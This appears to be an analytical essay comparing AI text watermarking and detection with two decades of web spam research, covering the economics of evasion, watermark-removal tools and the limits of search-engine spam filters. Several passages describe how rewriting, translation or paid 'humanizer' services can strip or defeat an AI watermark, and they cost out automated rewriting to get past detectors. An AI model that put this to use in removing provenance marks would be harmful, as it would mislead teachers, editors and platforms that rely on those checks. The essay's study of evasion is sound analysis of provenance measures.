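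The contrast has exceptions. Spammers also remove signs of spam, for example by spreading their pages over several sites to hide how many there are. And some attackers would rather forge a watermark than remove one. Puccetti finds that combining a watermark with signed metadata wouldn't stop them from editing malicious content into a marked text, because they can strip the metadata first. But most people who use AI gain nothing from making their text look more artificial. If human writers signed their work, instead of AI text being watermarked, the situation would be more like search, because someone hiding AI use would have to obtain a signature.

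Search engines had trouble with spammers, even though spammers had to build something to fool them. Watermarks should be easier to defeat because equally determined people only have to change a few words, so the history of web spam probably gives too optimistic a picture of how well watermarks will work.

### What a search engine controls

A search engine can choose which pages to show without identifying who wrote them. Google (2023) recalls that about ten years earlier, people worried about a rise in content mass-produced by humans. Nobody thought it reasonable to ban human writing, so Google worked on rewarding quality, and it takes the same approach to AI. Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* quotes the instructions for the people who assess Google's results. They should give the lowest rating to pages they strongly suspect were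 mass-produced without added value, even if they can't tell whether AI made them.

A provenance test is meant to show where a text came from, and somebody else then has to decide what to do about the result. Anthropic offers its watermark detector to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, among others. A search engine can respond to weak evidence with small changes and reverse them later, but a university panel has to find a student either guilty or not guilty.

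Some online platforms partly resemble search engines. They decide what their users see, so they could treat AI origin as one factor among many. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Substack has built Pangram's detector into its service, and LinkedIn was testing a "seems like AI slop" button in August.

Search engines can also judge a page by the rest of its website, which stays at the same address and builds up a record. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the overall quality of its domain, and its raters look at several pages of a site before they conclude that it is mass-producing content. This gives spammers a reason to buy domains that already have good reputations. Google's examples include casino content on a domain that an elementary school used to own.

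Copying can separate a text from other evidence of its origin. If someone pastes two paragraphs into an email, the recipient has no other pages to examine. The watermark remains in the copied words, but a short excerpt holds little signal, and the sender may have mixed it with other writing.

Anyone who holds many texts by the same writer can test them together, though. One 40-token text with 26 green tokens is too weak to flag, but ten such texts have 260 green tokens out of 400, which gives a z-score of 6. This works only if the tester counts all the writer's texts, since picking out the suspicious ones would raise an innocent person's score too. A platform with years of somebody's posts is in a much better position to detect a watermark than a reader with one paragraph.

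### A content farm, a student essay and a press release

A content farm that publishes thousands of AI-written pages to catch search traffic has a motive to evade detection and can alter its text freely. The search engine can re-evaluate the pages at any time, and it can penalize them regardless of whether AI wrote them. Google's spam policies list automated translation and synonym substitution among the ways people turn scraped text into spam, so the edits that might remove a watermark would not make the pages acceptable.

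Dias argues in Search Engine Journal that search engines will catch such "laundered slop" by its content, with or without a watermark. His employer sells a different way of becoming visible in AI answers, so he has an interest in making bulk AI text look like a bad investment, but Google's rules support his argument. Web spam is a very good guide to this case because the content farm is web spam, but it doesn't help with identifying text as AI-generated. Google says useful and original AI content might do well in its results, so a farm that published such pages could keep its ranking.

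Like a web spammer, a student who hands in an AI-written essay has a motive to evade detection and can easily alter the text, so the history of search is a good guide to what such students will try. It is much less help to teachers. A search engine can ignore who wrote a page and reward usefulness, but a teacher has to consider authorship because the exercise has a point only if the student does it.

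Monash Lens notes that the presence of a watermark can't show whether the author behaved badly. One student may write an essay in Portuguese and have Claude translate it, with the teacher's permission. Another may have Claude write the whole essay and then swap enough words to get under the detector's threshold. The detector would flag the first student but not the second, who cheated. A teacher can avoid this problem by watching how students write instead of testing the finished essay. Puccetti expects schools to make more use of self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can read.

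In the third case, a German company's press officer writes a press release and has Claude translate it into English. Anthropic says the translation will carry a watermark, because Claude chose every word. The law doesn't seem to require this, since the law firm Stephenson Harwood lists AI translations among the outputs that the Commission's guidelines exempt from marking. A journalist who tests the English version will correctly detect the watermark, but will be wrong to conclude that AI wrote the release.

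Suppose a rival company has Claude write its entire release and then runs it through a translation program that adds no watermark. Anthropic says translation can make its watermark undetectable, so a check may well find none in this release. The journalist would then find a watermark in the human writer's release but not in the one Claude wrote.

Web spam is a poor guide to how the German company will behave, because the company isn't trying to evade detection. That could change if newspapers began to throw away watermarked press releases. Honest companies would then have a reason to remove the watermarks and would start to behave more like spammers.

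### Weak evidence and the wrong question

Watermarks seem to me worth having for social and legal reasons even though they are easy to remove, provided that the people who use the results remember how weak the evidence can be. Many people who use AI text never try to hide it, and different decisions require different amounts of proof. A result that would fail in court may be enough for a publisher to ask a freelancer for early drafts. And somebody who has deliberately removed a watermark can hardly claim to have forgotten the disclosure rule.

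 The danger is that a teacher or an editor treats a weak result as proof.

Another criticism is that watermarks don't show what readers mostly want to know, which is whether a text is accurate and whether anybody takes responsibility for it. Adobe argues that checking only for a watermark tells you too little about a text that has passed through several editors and models. EU law partly reflects this concern. People who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, but according to the European Commission, they are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

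This criticism fits the press release and also search, where usefulness matters more than origin. It doesn't fit the essay, because the teacher needs to know who wrote it, or AI companies that want training data free of machine-written text. Search Engine Journal reports that these companies are buying old printed books by the pallet because the books date from before AI text became widespread. An author's signature on a new text is of little use to them if the author might have used AI to write it.

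## What attackers earn and what evasion costs them

Spam is a business, and a spammer will keep making pages as long as they bring in more than they cost. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories*, describe e-mail spam in the same way. For a web page, the condition is

visits × income per visit > production cost + evasion cost + expected loss from being caught

The expected loss is the chance of being caught multiplied by what the spammer would then lose, such as a fine or money frozen at a bank. In an invented example, a page gets 100 visits worth 5 cents each, so it earns $5. It cost $1 to make and $1 to disguise, and a 10% chance of losing $20 adds an expected loss of $2, which leaves an expected profit of $1. That profit would disappear if a search engine took away 20 of the visits, or if anyone cut the income per visit to 4 cents.

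A high detection rate won't necessarily put a spammer out of business. If a detector removes half of his visits but his pages cost almost nothing, he can make up the loss by producing twice as many. Someone who hides AI's part in a text may gain a grade or a vote instead of money, but they face the same three kinds of cost.

### A botnet that lost its best-paying scam

*Juice* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2013) describes a botnet of hacked websites under one operator's control. The sites ranked for popular searches and sent visitors on to scams. The researchers contacted about 40 owners of hacked sites before one sent them the attacker's code. They then ran modified copies that posed as part of the botnet, and tracked its sites from October 2011 to June 2012. Search results they had collected earlier showed where the botnet had sent its visitors since spring 2011.

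The botnet was small and stable. It had 695 active sites on average and used only 1,497 in total over nine months. Botnets that send e-mail spam had tens or hundreds of thousands of machines and could gain and lose thousands a day. More than half of the sites that dropped out of the smaller botnet had belonged to it for over two months. Owners rarely noticed the infection, because the code showed them their normal pages. When the researchers told nearly 70 owners that their sites were infected, only seven removed the code.

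The operator seems to have been under so little pressure that he could be careless and spend very little on evasion. His code included a list of backup addresses for the server that coordinated the botnet, but he hadn't registered any of them. His sites also kept linking to hundreds of sites that no longer belonged to the botnet.

His income was easier to disrupt. Until the summer of 2011, the botnet sent most visitors with Windows computers to fake antivirus software, which invents an infection and charges the user to remove it. It sent Mac and Linux users, who were probably no use to that scam, to an advertising network that paid for each click. Then the FBI led a crackdown on the fake antivirus industry. From July onwards, hardly any of the botnet's search results still led to a scam.

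The operator spent the following months trying other ways to make money. He sent visitors to pages that infected their computers, then to shops selling pirated software, and he sent Windows users to the pay-per-click network too. None of this brought activity back to its earlier level, and by December the botnet had stopped redirecting visitors, though it still had hundreds of hacked sites. The operator's costs had barely changed, so the most likely explanation is that a visit had become worth much less to him.

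This is one botnet, and Google had also begun to put warnings on more of its pages that spring, so the crackdown may not be the only cause of the decline. But a shortage of hacked sites can't explain it.

### What demotion, warnings and seizures did to counterfeit sales

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) studied shops that sold counterfeit luxury goods. The researchers searched Google every day from November 2013 to July 2014 for 1,600 phrases such as "cheap louis vuitton", 100 for each of sixteen brands or types of product, and checked the top 100 results. They found 27,000 doorway sites, which led to 7,484 shops. They used similarities in the pages' code to trace more than half of the spam results to 52 campaigns.

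They also estimated sales from the shops' order numbers, which ran in sequence. If a test order one Monday is number 1,000 and another a week later is number 1,070, customers started about 70 orders in between. The researchers placed 1,408 test orders at 290 shops, stopping before paying. The method overstates sales because some customers also gave up at the payment page, but it shows whether trade is rising or falling.

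One shop selling fake Chanel had left its visitor statistics open to the public. It received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014 and took roughly one order for every 151 visits. The researchers say a counterfeit of a $2,400 handbag sells for about $250 and can cost as little as $20 to make. If the shop sold bags like that, it earned up to $230 per order, or about $1.50 per visit, before shipping and card fees. A new domain costs a few dollars, so a handful of visits would pay for one.

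Demotion in search results seems to have worked when it was thorough. The largest campaign lost most of its places in the top 100 in mid-December 2013, and Google labelled half of the remaining results as hacked. Orders at its shops fell soon afterwards, and the shops then stopped processing orders. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the campaign had stopped promoting them. Another campaign had almost no results in the top 10 for most of March 2014 but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. So pushing spam off the first page may not be enough to reduce orders.

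Google's warning label, "This site may be hacked", did much less. It appeared on only 2.5% of the spam results, although most of the doorways were hacked sites, partly because Google usually labelled a site's home page while the spam was on other pages. Labelling every spam result from the same sites would have raised the number of warnings by about half, but still left more than 95% of the spam results unlabelled. Doorways that got a label had typically been in the results for 13 to 32 days by then. Users could also click straight through the warning.

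Brand owners could take the stronger step of seizing a shop's domain with a court's permission. Two firms working for brands seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years, but only 290 of the 7,484 shops in the study (3.9%) lost their domains during its eight months. Those shops had been in the search results for about seven to ten weeks by the time they lost them.

Seizing a shop's domain stopped sales at that address, but in 187 of the 290 cases the campaign redirected its doorways to a new shop, on average within 7 days of a seizure by one firm and 15 days by the other. One campaign replaced a seized Abercrombie shop in less than 24 hours. The fake Chanel shop had already moved by the time its first domain was seized on 11 July, so the seizure did it almost no harm.

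According to Wang and colleagues, the legal process to seize a domain can cost 50 to 100 times as much as the domain. If a domain costs $5, a brand might spend $250 to $500 to make the seller spend another $5. Brands lowered the cost per domain by seizing hundreds or thousands in one case, but they had to wait until they had enough domains, which gave each shop more time to sell.

Customs seizures did not change the result much either. The researchers collected 279,000 records covering nine months from a supplier's website where anyone could look up shipments. Customs had seized about 19,000 of the parcels, or 7%. Replacing every lost $20 bag would add roughly $1.50 to the seller's average cost for a $250 order.

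*A Comprehensive Approach to Undermining Search Result Poisoning*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, draws on this work and concludes that such reactive measures are expensive and bring only marginal benefits. That seems right for labels and seizures as the companies used them then. What happened to the largest campaign suggests that demotion can work better, provided it covers nearly all of a campaign's pages.

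### About a dollar per page per month

Most web spam earns far less than a fake Chanel shop. *Characterizing Long-tail SEO Spam on Cloud Web Hosting Services* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) examines spammers who target long, specific searches, such as "green coffee bean cleanse australia", which are rare but have little competition. The spammers hosted their pages cheaply or for free on services such as Google Drive and Amazon S3. Search engines and blacklists could not simply block these services, because so many honest people used them too.

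The researchers found 318,470 such pages. They could estimate income for only one campaign, which had 384 pages on Google Drive advertising "free" e-books. Its links went through a link-shortening service that published click counts. In October 2014 people clicked 1,495 times. Earlier research had estimated income at 26.5 cents per click, which gives $396 for the month. By January 2015 the estimate had risen to $665.

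The campaign earned about $1 per page in October and $1.70 in January. These figures are rough because the researchers measured the clicks but assumed the income per click, and one campaign may not be typical. Each page got only about four clicks a month, but the campaign was worthwhile because the pages cost so little.

Evasion also took little work in this business. The average spam page survived for about seven weeks before the hosting company removed it, but one group of pages that disguised its links with a short script lasted more than 15 weeks. Somebody had to write that script only once. If it took a day and the spammer used it on 1,000 pages, evasion took about half a minute of work per page, in return for twice the income.

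### Banks were harder to replace than websites

Many spammers work on commission for an affiliate programme, which runs the shops, takes the payments and ships the goods. For medicines, the spammer typically got 40% of the sale price. Some programmes that advertised by e-mail also paid the search botnet studied in *Juice*, so research on e-mail spam is relevant to web spam too.

Levchenko and colleagues followed this trade from the first click to delivery. They collected nearly a billion links from spam e-mails over three months in 2010, worked out which programmes were behind them, and bought pills, fake watches and pirated software. The company that issued their credit cards told them which banks had received the money. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods in the spam they collected.

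Spammers could buy domains in bulk for less than $1 each, and thousands of companies offered hosting. But few banks would knowingly take them as customers, and a new merchant account, which a business needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to set up. Banks also held back part of the revenue, commonly 10% for 90 to 180 days, to cover refunds and fines. If a seller had sales of $1 million a month, the bank would be holding $300,000 to $600,000 of its money, and the seller could lose it all if the bank closed the account.

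Payment companies and brand owners soon put the idea into practice. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the effect by making 429 successful purchases from 40 affiliate programmes over about two years. They also obtained records of the merchant accounts brand owners had complained about. Whenever a programme stopped using an account, the researchers checked where their next payment went.

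| Next purchase after an account fell out of use | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Across all accounts, McCoy and colleagues made no further successful purchase in 21% of cases with a complaint and 18% without, nearly the same share. Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. The change itself was expensive because sellers lost sales during the move and often had to leave behind the money the old bank was holding, possibly more than $1 million in many cases.

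The results for software look better, but they are based on six of 16 accounts, though other evidence supports them. One software maker had complained about every programme and then about each new account that a programme opened, so any bank that took on these sellers could expect a complaint at once. Several programmes announced that they were closing, and a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. Action against medicine sellers was less consistent, and those sellers were richer and better organised.

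Fines also raised the expected loss. Krebs on Security (2012) quotes the manager of a pharmacy programme as saying that, starting in November 2011, Visa imposed a $25,000 fine for every domain that sold brands such as Viagra. Even a 1% chance of such a fine adds $250 to the expected cost of a $1 domain. The manager also complained that some banks had stopped serving pharmacies entirely.

The sellers adapted, but their countermeasures often lost them customers. Some pharmacies began to ask new customers for a copy of their identity card, to keep out investigators making test purchases. An affiliate of one programme complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Other sellers replaced Viagra with a generic version that American customers might not recognise, or told the bank that they sold cosmetics or groceries. By 2016 counterfeit shops depended on "bullet-proof" card processors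 to stay profitable, according to the summary of a talk at USENIX (2016). So the trade survived the pressure on payments, but sellers had to pay specialists to get round it.

The pages on cloud hosting had a similar weak point. Nearly all of them earned money through affiliate networks, including Amazon's, and Liao and colleagues traced 225,008 pages to 342 affiliate accounts. Closing one account would have cut off the income from more than 600 pages on average, even if nobody had detected the pages.

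### The cost of rewriting a 700-word page

A language model can now write such a page, and another can rewrite it to disturb a watermark or get past a detector. At three-quarters of a word per token, 700 words are about 930 tokens. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens it reads and $10 per million it writes. These are illustrative round numbers, and actual prices vary widely between models.

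Writing the page then costs 0.93 cents, ignoring the short prompt. The rewrite costs another 1.12 cents, because the second model has to read 930 tokens and write about as many. The total is about 2 cents. Evasion more than doubles the cost of the page, but that is not a serious deterrent given the income.

A page that earns a dollar a month and survives for the average seven weeks brings in about $1.65. The rewrite lowers the profit from $1.64 to $1.63. At 26.5 cents a click, one click pays for 13 rewritten pages. A model that cost ten times as much, or used ten times as many tokens to reason before answering, would raise the total cost per page to 20 cents and still leave a profit of more than $1.40.

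The income estimate is more than ten years old, and a page probably earns less now. Google's AI summaries roughly coincide with a halving of clicks on ordinary results, and anyone can fill the web with competing pages at the same low cost. Even if income fell by 95%, to 8 cents a page, the rewritten page would still earn four times what it cost. Profit depends on the average income per page, so most pages can earn nothing if a few do well.

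A spammer who rewrites a page may lose more money from the drop in quality than he spends on tokens. If the rewritten page reads slightly worse and loses 1% of its visits, he loses 1.65 cents, which is more than he paid to run the model. A defence that forced him to damage his text would therefore cost him more than one that only made him run it through another model.

An editor paid $15 an hour who spends 20 minutes on each page costs $5 a page, three times what the page earns. If only a person could reliably remove a watermark, content farms would lose money by removing watermarks from pages in bulk. Whether watermarks can hurt content farms therefore depends on how well cheap automatic rewriting removes them.

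The value of removing a watermark also depends on whether anyone punishes the farm for having one. Google's spam rules don't, so a farm that cares only about its Google ranking may have no reason to pay for removal.

### The market for removal services

Web spammers often bought what they needed from specialists. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) describes a black market where criminals buy parts separately and assemble them into new schemes. This makes evasion cheaper, because a specialist solves a problem once and spreads the cost over many customers.

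A similar trade exists for AI text, though much of it operates in the open. "Humanizers", services that rework AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing, were already in business when Anthropic announced its watermark. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) counts such services among the suppliers of a market for watermark removal that appeared within days of the announcement.

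Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* that US Google searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60% in a week. A free remover had more than 4,500 stars on GitHub by 13 August and more than 14,000 by 19 August. Its developer said the first version took him about five hours, which would be about 18 seconds of work per user if 1,000 people used it.

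These numbers measure interest and are only weak evidence of use. A GitHub star is closer to a bookmark than a sale, and the searches may have started from a low level. Not everyone interested had something to hide. Some Claude subscribers cancelled because they disliked the watermark, and the developer of the popular remover says he supports attribution but objects to marking text that Claude only helped to edit.

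It's also unclear whether the removal tools worked. SC Media noted in mid-August that nobody could verify the sellers' claims, because Anthropic had not released its detection method. Many of the tools did not change the word choices that carry the watermark. Customers may never find out whether the watermark was removed, so bad services can stay in business, which helps the defenders somewhat.

### Which attackers a small extra cost would stop

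People who live off advertising or affiliate commissions should be the most sensitive to the cost of each page among those who might want to hide AI text, because they make many pages and earn little from each. One extra cent per page matters only for pages that were barely profitable. At $2 a page, the business in the example above would lose money.

Fraud pays much better per success. If a seller of fake handbags uses AI to write his product pages, the $230 from one sale pays for about 20,000 rewrites. Someone who uses AI text to win a victim's trust and then steals thousands of dollars can afford to have a person check every message. A fraudster may not need to remove a watermark, since his victims are unlikely to test for one, but he would have a reason to if e-mail providers or marketplaces did. Even then, experience with counterfeit goods suggests that action against his bank account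 would hinder him more than a higher price for text.

People who spread political messages often spend money without expecting to earn any, so it is more useful to compare the cost of evasion with their budget. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign has $10,000 and each post costs 1 cent to write and 10 cents for accounts and promotion. The campaign can afford about 91,000 posts. Adding a 1-cent rewrite to each post cuts that by 8%, to about 83,000, which would hardly change the campaign's plans. Cutting off customer payments doesn't work either, because the campaign has no customers, but a platform can still close its accounts and make it pay for new ones.

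A student cares much more about the chance of being caught than about the price of the text. Suppose an AI-written essay saves eight hours of work, which the student values at $15 an hour, or $120. If there is a 5% chance of being caught and the punishment is as bad as losing $5,000, the expected loss is $250, which is more than the essay saves. If a humanizer cuts the risk to 1%, the expected loss falls to $50, and cheating is worthwhile as long as the service costs less than $70. So a student might pay thousands of times the 1 cent that the computing costs.

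Few students do this calculation, and they can't know the real risk. Their beliefs about the detector and the humanizer may influence them more than how well either works. A little extra trouble could deter a student who only wanted to save half an hour, but one who is about to fail the course will probably accept both the trouble and the price.

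## How often web spam got past search engines, from 2004 to 2026

Evading a search engine's spam detection is worthwhile only if it works often enough, and there is no reliable public figure for how often it does. Researchers have instead measured what share of search results is spam, how long spam pages stay in the results, and how many spam pages a detector catches in a hand-labelled collection.

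### Why none of these is an evasion rate

An evasion rate is the share of all attempted spam pages that reach the search results, so it can't be calculated from the results alone, which omit the pages the engine blocked. Suppose spammers make 1,000 pages one year and 100 reach the results. The next year they make 4,000 pages and 120 reach the results. Users see 20% more spam, although the evasion rate has fallen from 10% to 3%.

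Researchers also miss some spam, because a page that gets past the search engine's software may well get past theirs too. The spam that is hardest to detect is therefore the most likely to be missing from the count.

Measurements of how long spam pages survive have similar gaps. They leave out pages that the search engine blocks immediately, and a page that switches to a trick the researchers' software can't detect appears to have been cleaned up.

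With a labelled collection, researchers can count exactly how many spam pages a detector catches and misses, at least among those the labellers recognised as spam. But the spammers made those pages before the detector existed, so they had no chance to adapt to it. A vendor's detection rate on unaltered AI text likewise doesn't measure how well the detector works when people try to evade it.

### Word counts and keyword stuffing

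Early search engines relied mainly on the words on a page, and keyword stuffing made that signal nearly worthless by itself. One response was to look for statistical signs of mass production. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork looked for signs such as long host names full of dashes and digits, or sites where every page has almost the same number of words.

In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues extended this approach to the text itself. They drew a random sample of 17,168 English pages from 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had collected in August 2004, and judged each by hand. They labelled 2,364 (13.8%) as spam. MSN Search already used several spam filters when it collected pages, so much of this spam had presumably got past them.

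Some simple measurements helped identify spam. Spammers ran words together, as in "freepictures", to reach people who left out the space when searching, and half of the pages with an average word length of eight letters were spam. Repetitive pages shrink more when compressed, and 70% of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less were spam. Pages filled with random dictionary words had unusually few common words such as "the", and their three-word sequences were rare in ordinary English.

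The best single clue, compressibility, caught only 28% of the spam, so Ntoulas and colleagues combined the clues in decision trees, which sort pages by a series of simple tests. They trained ten trees, giving extra weight to the pages that earlier trees had got wrong, and combined their votes. The combined trees caught 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 honest pages, or 1.3%.

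That is a good result, but it was measured on pages made by spammers who had never seen the detector. Ntoulas and colleagues expected its performance to decline. They noted that a spammer could defeat one of their tests by adding common words to a meaningless page, though they thought it would be hard to fool all the tests at once.

The 2010 fake antivirus campaign suggests that evading detection became easier. Its script filled pages with snippets from real search results, which contain ordinary language about the right subject. I know of no test of the 2004 detector on those pages, but several of its clues would probably have been much weaker on them than on pages of random words.

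### Links and link farms

Google's founders counted links because links are harder to fake than words. The PageRank formula that Brin and Page published, with its usual constant of 0.85, gives every page 0.15 plus 0.85 times the PageRank it receives through links. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15. If a spammer makes 100 such pages, each of whose only link goes to his shop, the shop scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15, or 12.9.

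He can do better if the shop links back to all 100 pages, because its score then flows through the farm and returns. If t is the shop's score and b is the score of each farm page, then

b = 0.15 + 0.85 × t/100

t = 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × b

Substituting the first equation into the second gives t = 12.9 + 0.7225t, so t is about 46.5. The average web page scores about 1 under this formula, so the spammer's shop scores about 46 times the average without a link from anyone else. With 1,000 farm pages, it would score about 460.

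Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Link Spam Alliances* worked out which link farm structures are best and showed that several spammers can all gain by connecting their farms. For example, if two spammers with 100 farm pages each had their shops link only to each other, each shop would score 86 instead of 46.5.

PageRank is vulnerable to spam because it gives every new page a small score, and pages are easy to make. But link farms are conspicuous because their pages link to one another far more than legitimate pages do. A detector can use this by judging a site partly by its neighbours, since linked sites tend to be both spam or both legitimate. *Know your neighbors* (2006) combined this clue with the content of the pages.

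Spammers responded by placing their links on other people's websites. In the campaign that John and colleagues analysed, each hacked site linked to 202 other hacked sites on average. A second group of attackers used 120 pages on hacked WordPress blogs, each with 500 links to spam pages. The links changed with every visit, and the sites they led to changed daily. The spam pages didn't start linking to one another until January 2011, which suggests that the attackers were still experimenting with ways to rank higher.

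### The WEBSPAM-UK collections

Studies that use different data are hard to compare, so researchers also built shared collections. WEBSPAM-UK2006 and WEBSPAM-UK2007 contain websites from the .uk domain, with a labelled sample for training and testing detectors. Public competitions used both. *The Classification Power of Web Features* (Erdélyi, Benczúr and colleagues, 2014) reports that 19.8% of the labelled sites were spam in the 2006 collection and 5.3% in the 2007 collection.

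The 2006 crawl of British sites used a different strategy from the later one, so it may have reached a different part of the web. The difference between the two crawls therefore doesn't show that British web spam fell by almost three-quarters in a year.

The 2008 competition scored detectors by the chance that they would rate a random spam site as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 50%. The winner reached 85%, and Erdélyi and colleagues later reached 90% on the same collection. They also reached 89% with a small set of clues that required only a few pages from each site and used no information about links.

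This was real progress in machine learning, but it was still tested on spam from 2007. The test was also small. It covered 2,053 sites, of which only about 96 (4.7%) were spam.

### Hacked sites and hidden redirects

To detect spam by inspecting pages, a search engine has to see what users will see, and cloaking prevents that. Hacked sites make detection harder still because most of their pages are legitimate and the site may have a long record without spam. The small botnet described earlier by Wang and colleagues combined hacked sites, cloaking and keyword stuffing.

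The fake antivirus campaign of 2010 hid its scam from search engines without cloaking. It showed the search engine and the user the same page, including a picture of a video player, and sent visitors to the scam only when they moved the mouse over the picture. Search engine crawlers don't usually move a mouse, so they missed the scam even though they visited almost half of the hacked sites within four hours of the attack and nearly 85% within a day.

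John and colleagues estimate that the campaign's nearly 37 million pages sent about 81,000 visitors to the scam, or about one for every 450 pages. Most of the pages must have failed, either because a search engine left them out or ranked them too low, or because nobody searched for their phrases. A campaign can therefore bring in many victims even if nearly every page fails.

John and colleagues built deSEO, a detector that worked without seeing through the disguise. It looked for sites that suddenly had many new addresses containing popular search phrases, and then for the same pattern of addresses on many unrelated sites. In February 2011 they checked live search results against these patterns and found at least one malicious link for 36% of their searches. Neither Google's list of dangerous sites nor Internet Explorer's blocked any of these links at the time.

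The 36% figure comes from 120 search phrases that the researchers typed in by hand, examining the top 100 results from each engine. Half of the phrases were popular searches from Google Trends, and the other half came from the attackers' own pages.

| | Popular phrases (60) | Attackers' phrases (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches with a malicious link | 16 | 27 |
| Malicious links found on Google | 39 | 124 |
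| Bing searches with a malicious link | 0 | 1 |
| Malicious links found on Bing | 0 | 1 |

On Google, 27% of searches for popular phrases returned at least one malicious link. If every search returned 100 results, only 163 of the 12,000 results were malicious, or 1.4%. Many of these were on later pages that few people visit. But all the matches came from two address patterns, so the researchers would have missed any attack that used a different one.

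Bing's single malicious link doesn't show that Bing had a better detector. The attackers may have concentrated on Google because it had more users, or Bing may have ranked their pages lower for reasons unrelated to spam.

### Drug searches from 2010 to 2013

The best evidence on how the contest changed over time comes from Leontiadis, Moore and Christin's *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (2014). They collected Google results from April 2010 to September 2013 for 218 drug queries, ranging from "prozac side effects" to "vicodin without a prescription". They examined hacked sites that redirected search visitors to unlicensed pharmacies, often through a middleman's server.

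From November 2010 to September 2013, 38.8% of the search results examined were hacked sites that were redirecting visitors. Another 16.9% were unlicensed pharmacies appearing under their own names, and 0.2% were licensed pharmacies. Redirecting sites were also the largest category for harmless searches, so they didn't only reach people looking for illegal offers.

The share of redirecting sites rose from about 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012. Google made two relevant changes during that time, and neither stopped the rise.

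The first came on 23 February 2011, when Google began to demote low-quality pages (the change now known as Panda). The share of redirecting results fell by 2.3 percentage points, a small but statistically significant drop. In May the share began to rise sharply, and the typical share in June was 15.5 points higher than in April. If the attackers were reacting to Google, they took about three months at most.

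The second change was that Google gradually stopped passing search phrases on to websites, between October 2011 and March 2012. Before that, when somebody clicked on a search result, the browser sent the website the address of the results page, which included the search phrase. A hacked site could use the phrase to redirect people who had searched for drugs, and show its normal pages to everyone else, including its owner.

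The share of redirecting results was 9.9 percentage points higher after the change than before it, even though the change should have disrupted the attack. Google had announced its plans well in advance so that honest websites could prepare, which gave the attackers the same notice. Some used cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, to recognise real users while still looking harmless to crawlers. Others put a pharmacy shopfront directly on the hacked site.

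Faster cleaning of hacked sites also failed to reduce their share of search results. The median time a hacked site kept redirecting visitors from the search results fell from about a month in 2010 to about two weeks in 2013. But the number of hacked sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four by late 2012. Attackers seem to have made up for the shorter lifetimes by hacking more sites.

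Over the whole period, half of the hacked sites stopped redirecting or left the results within 19 days, but 17% lasted at least six months and 459 lasted two years or more. The attackers may have changed their targets. In the 2004 sample, Ntoulas and colleagues had found no spam on .edu sites, which mostly belong to American universities. By 2010, hacked .edu sites were redirecting visitors who had searched for drugs, and they stayed infected longer than most. Their owners later began to clean them up as quickly as others did, and .org sites then took longer to clean up.

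The share of redirecting results began to fall in early 2013, and dropped by roughly 20 percentage points. Firefox, Safari and then Chrome had switched to encrypted searches between July 2012 and January 2013, which hid the search phrase from websites. Leontiadis and colleagues say they can't prove that this caused the fall, but they think it plausible. If they are right, a privacy measure reduced this attack more than Google's attempt to demote bad pages did.

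Throughout 2013, direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common as redirects became rarer, and vice versa. Redirecting sites were still the largest category in the search results at the end of the study.

The researchers also checked whether they had merely stopped recognising the attack. Nearly a fifth of all results fitted none of their categories. In February 2014 they submitted saved portions of these pages' code to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. It flagged 19.5% of the unclassified results as malicious, and the share had risen in 2013. This hidden spam made up at most 7% of all results in 2013, so it can't explain the whole fall of 20 points, but it would have made the fall look larger than it was.

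### Product reviews and Google's own figures

Hacking continued after the study ended. *Remedying Web Hijacking*, by Li, Ho and colleagues, covers 760,935 incidents that Google identified between July 2014 and June 2015. That number includes only what Google caught, so it could rise or fall because attackers' activity changed or because Google's detectors got better or worse.

By the 2020s, researchers also worried about a less criminal kind of page, the product review written mainly to earn commissions. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) followed 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the reviews in the results contained affiliate links, although only a small share of product reviews on the wider web did. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. Review spam repeatedly left and re-entered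 the results as search engines and site owners adjusted to each other.

An affiliate link doesn't make a page spam, since a careful reviewer may use one to pay for the work. Bevendorff and colleagues found it increasingly hard to distinguish useful pages from spam. Their study is good evidence that commercial optimisation works, but we can't calculate an evasion rate from it, because that would require deciding which pages are spam.

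Google's own figures are more favorable. In April 2024 it said that its latest changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, more than the 40% it had expected. It has also said for years that its systems keep search more than 99% free of spam. Google hasn't released the data that outsiders would need to check either figure.

Even if both claims are true, we can learn little from them about how often spam evaded Google's filters. A 45% reduction might take the share of poor content from 2% to 1.1% or from 20% to 11%. The 99% figure presumably leaves out spam that Google didn't recognise, and an average over all searches can hide a lot of spam in a few profitable topics. Searches for Viagra, for example, could be full of spam without changing the average much, because they are a small share of all searches.

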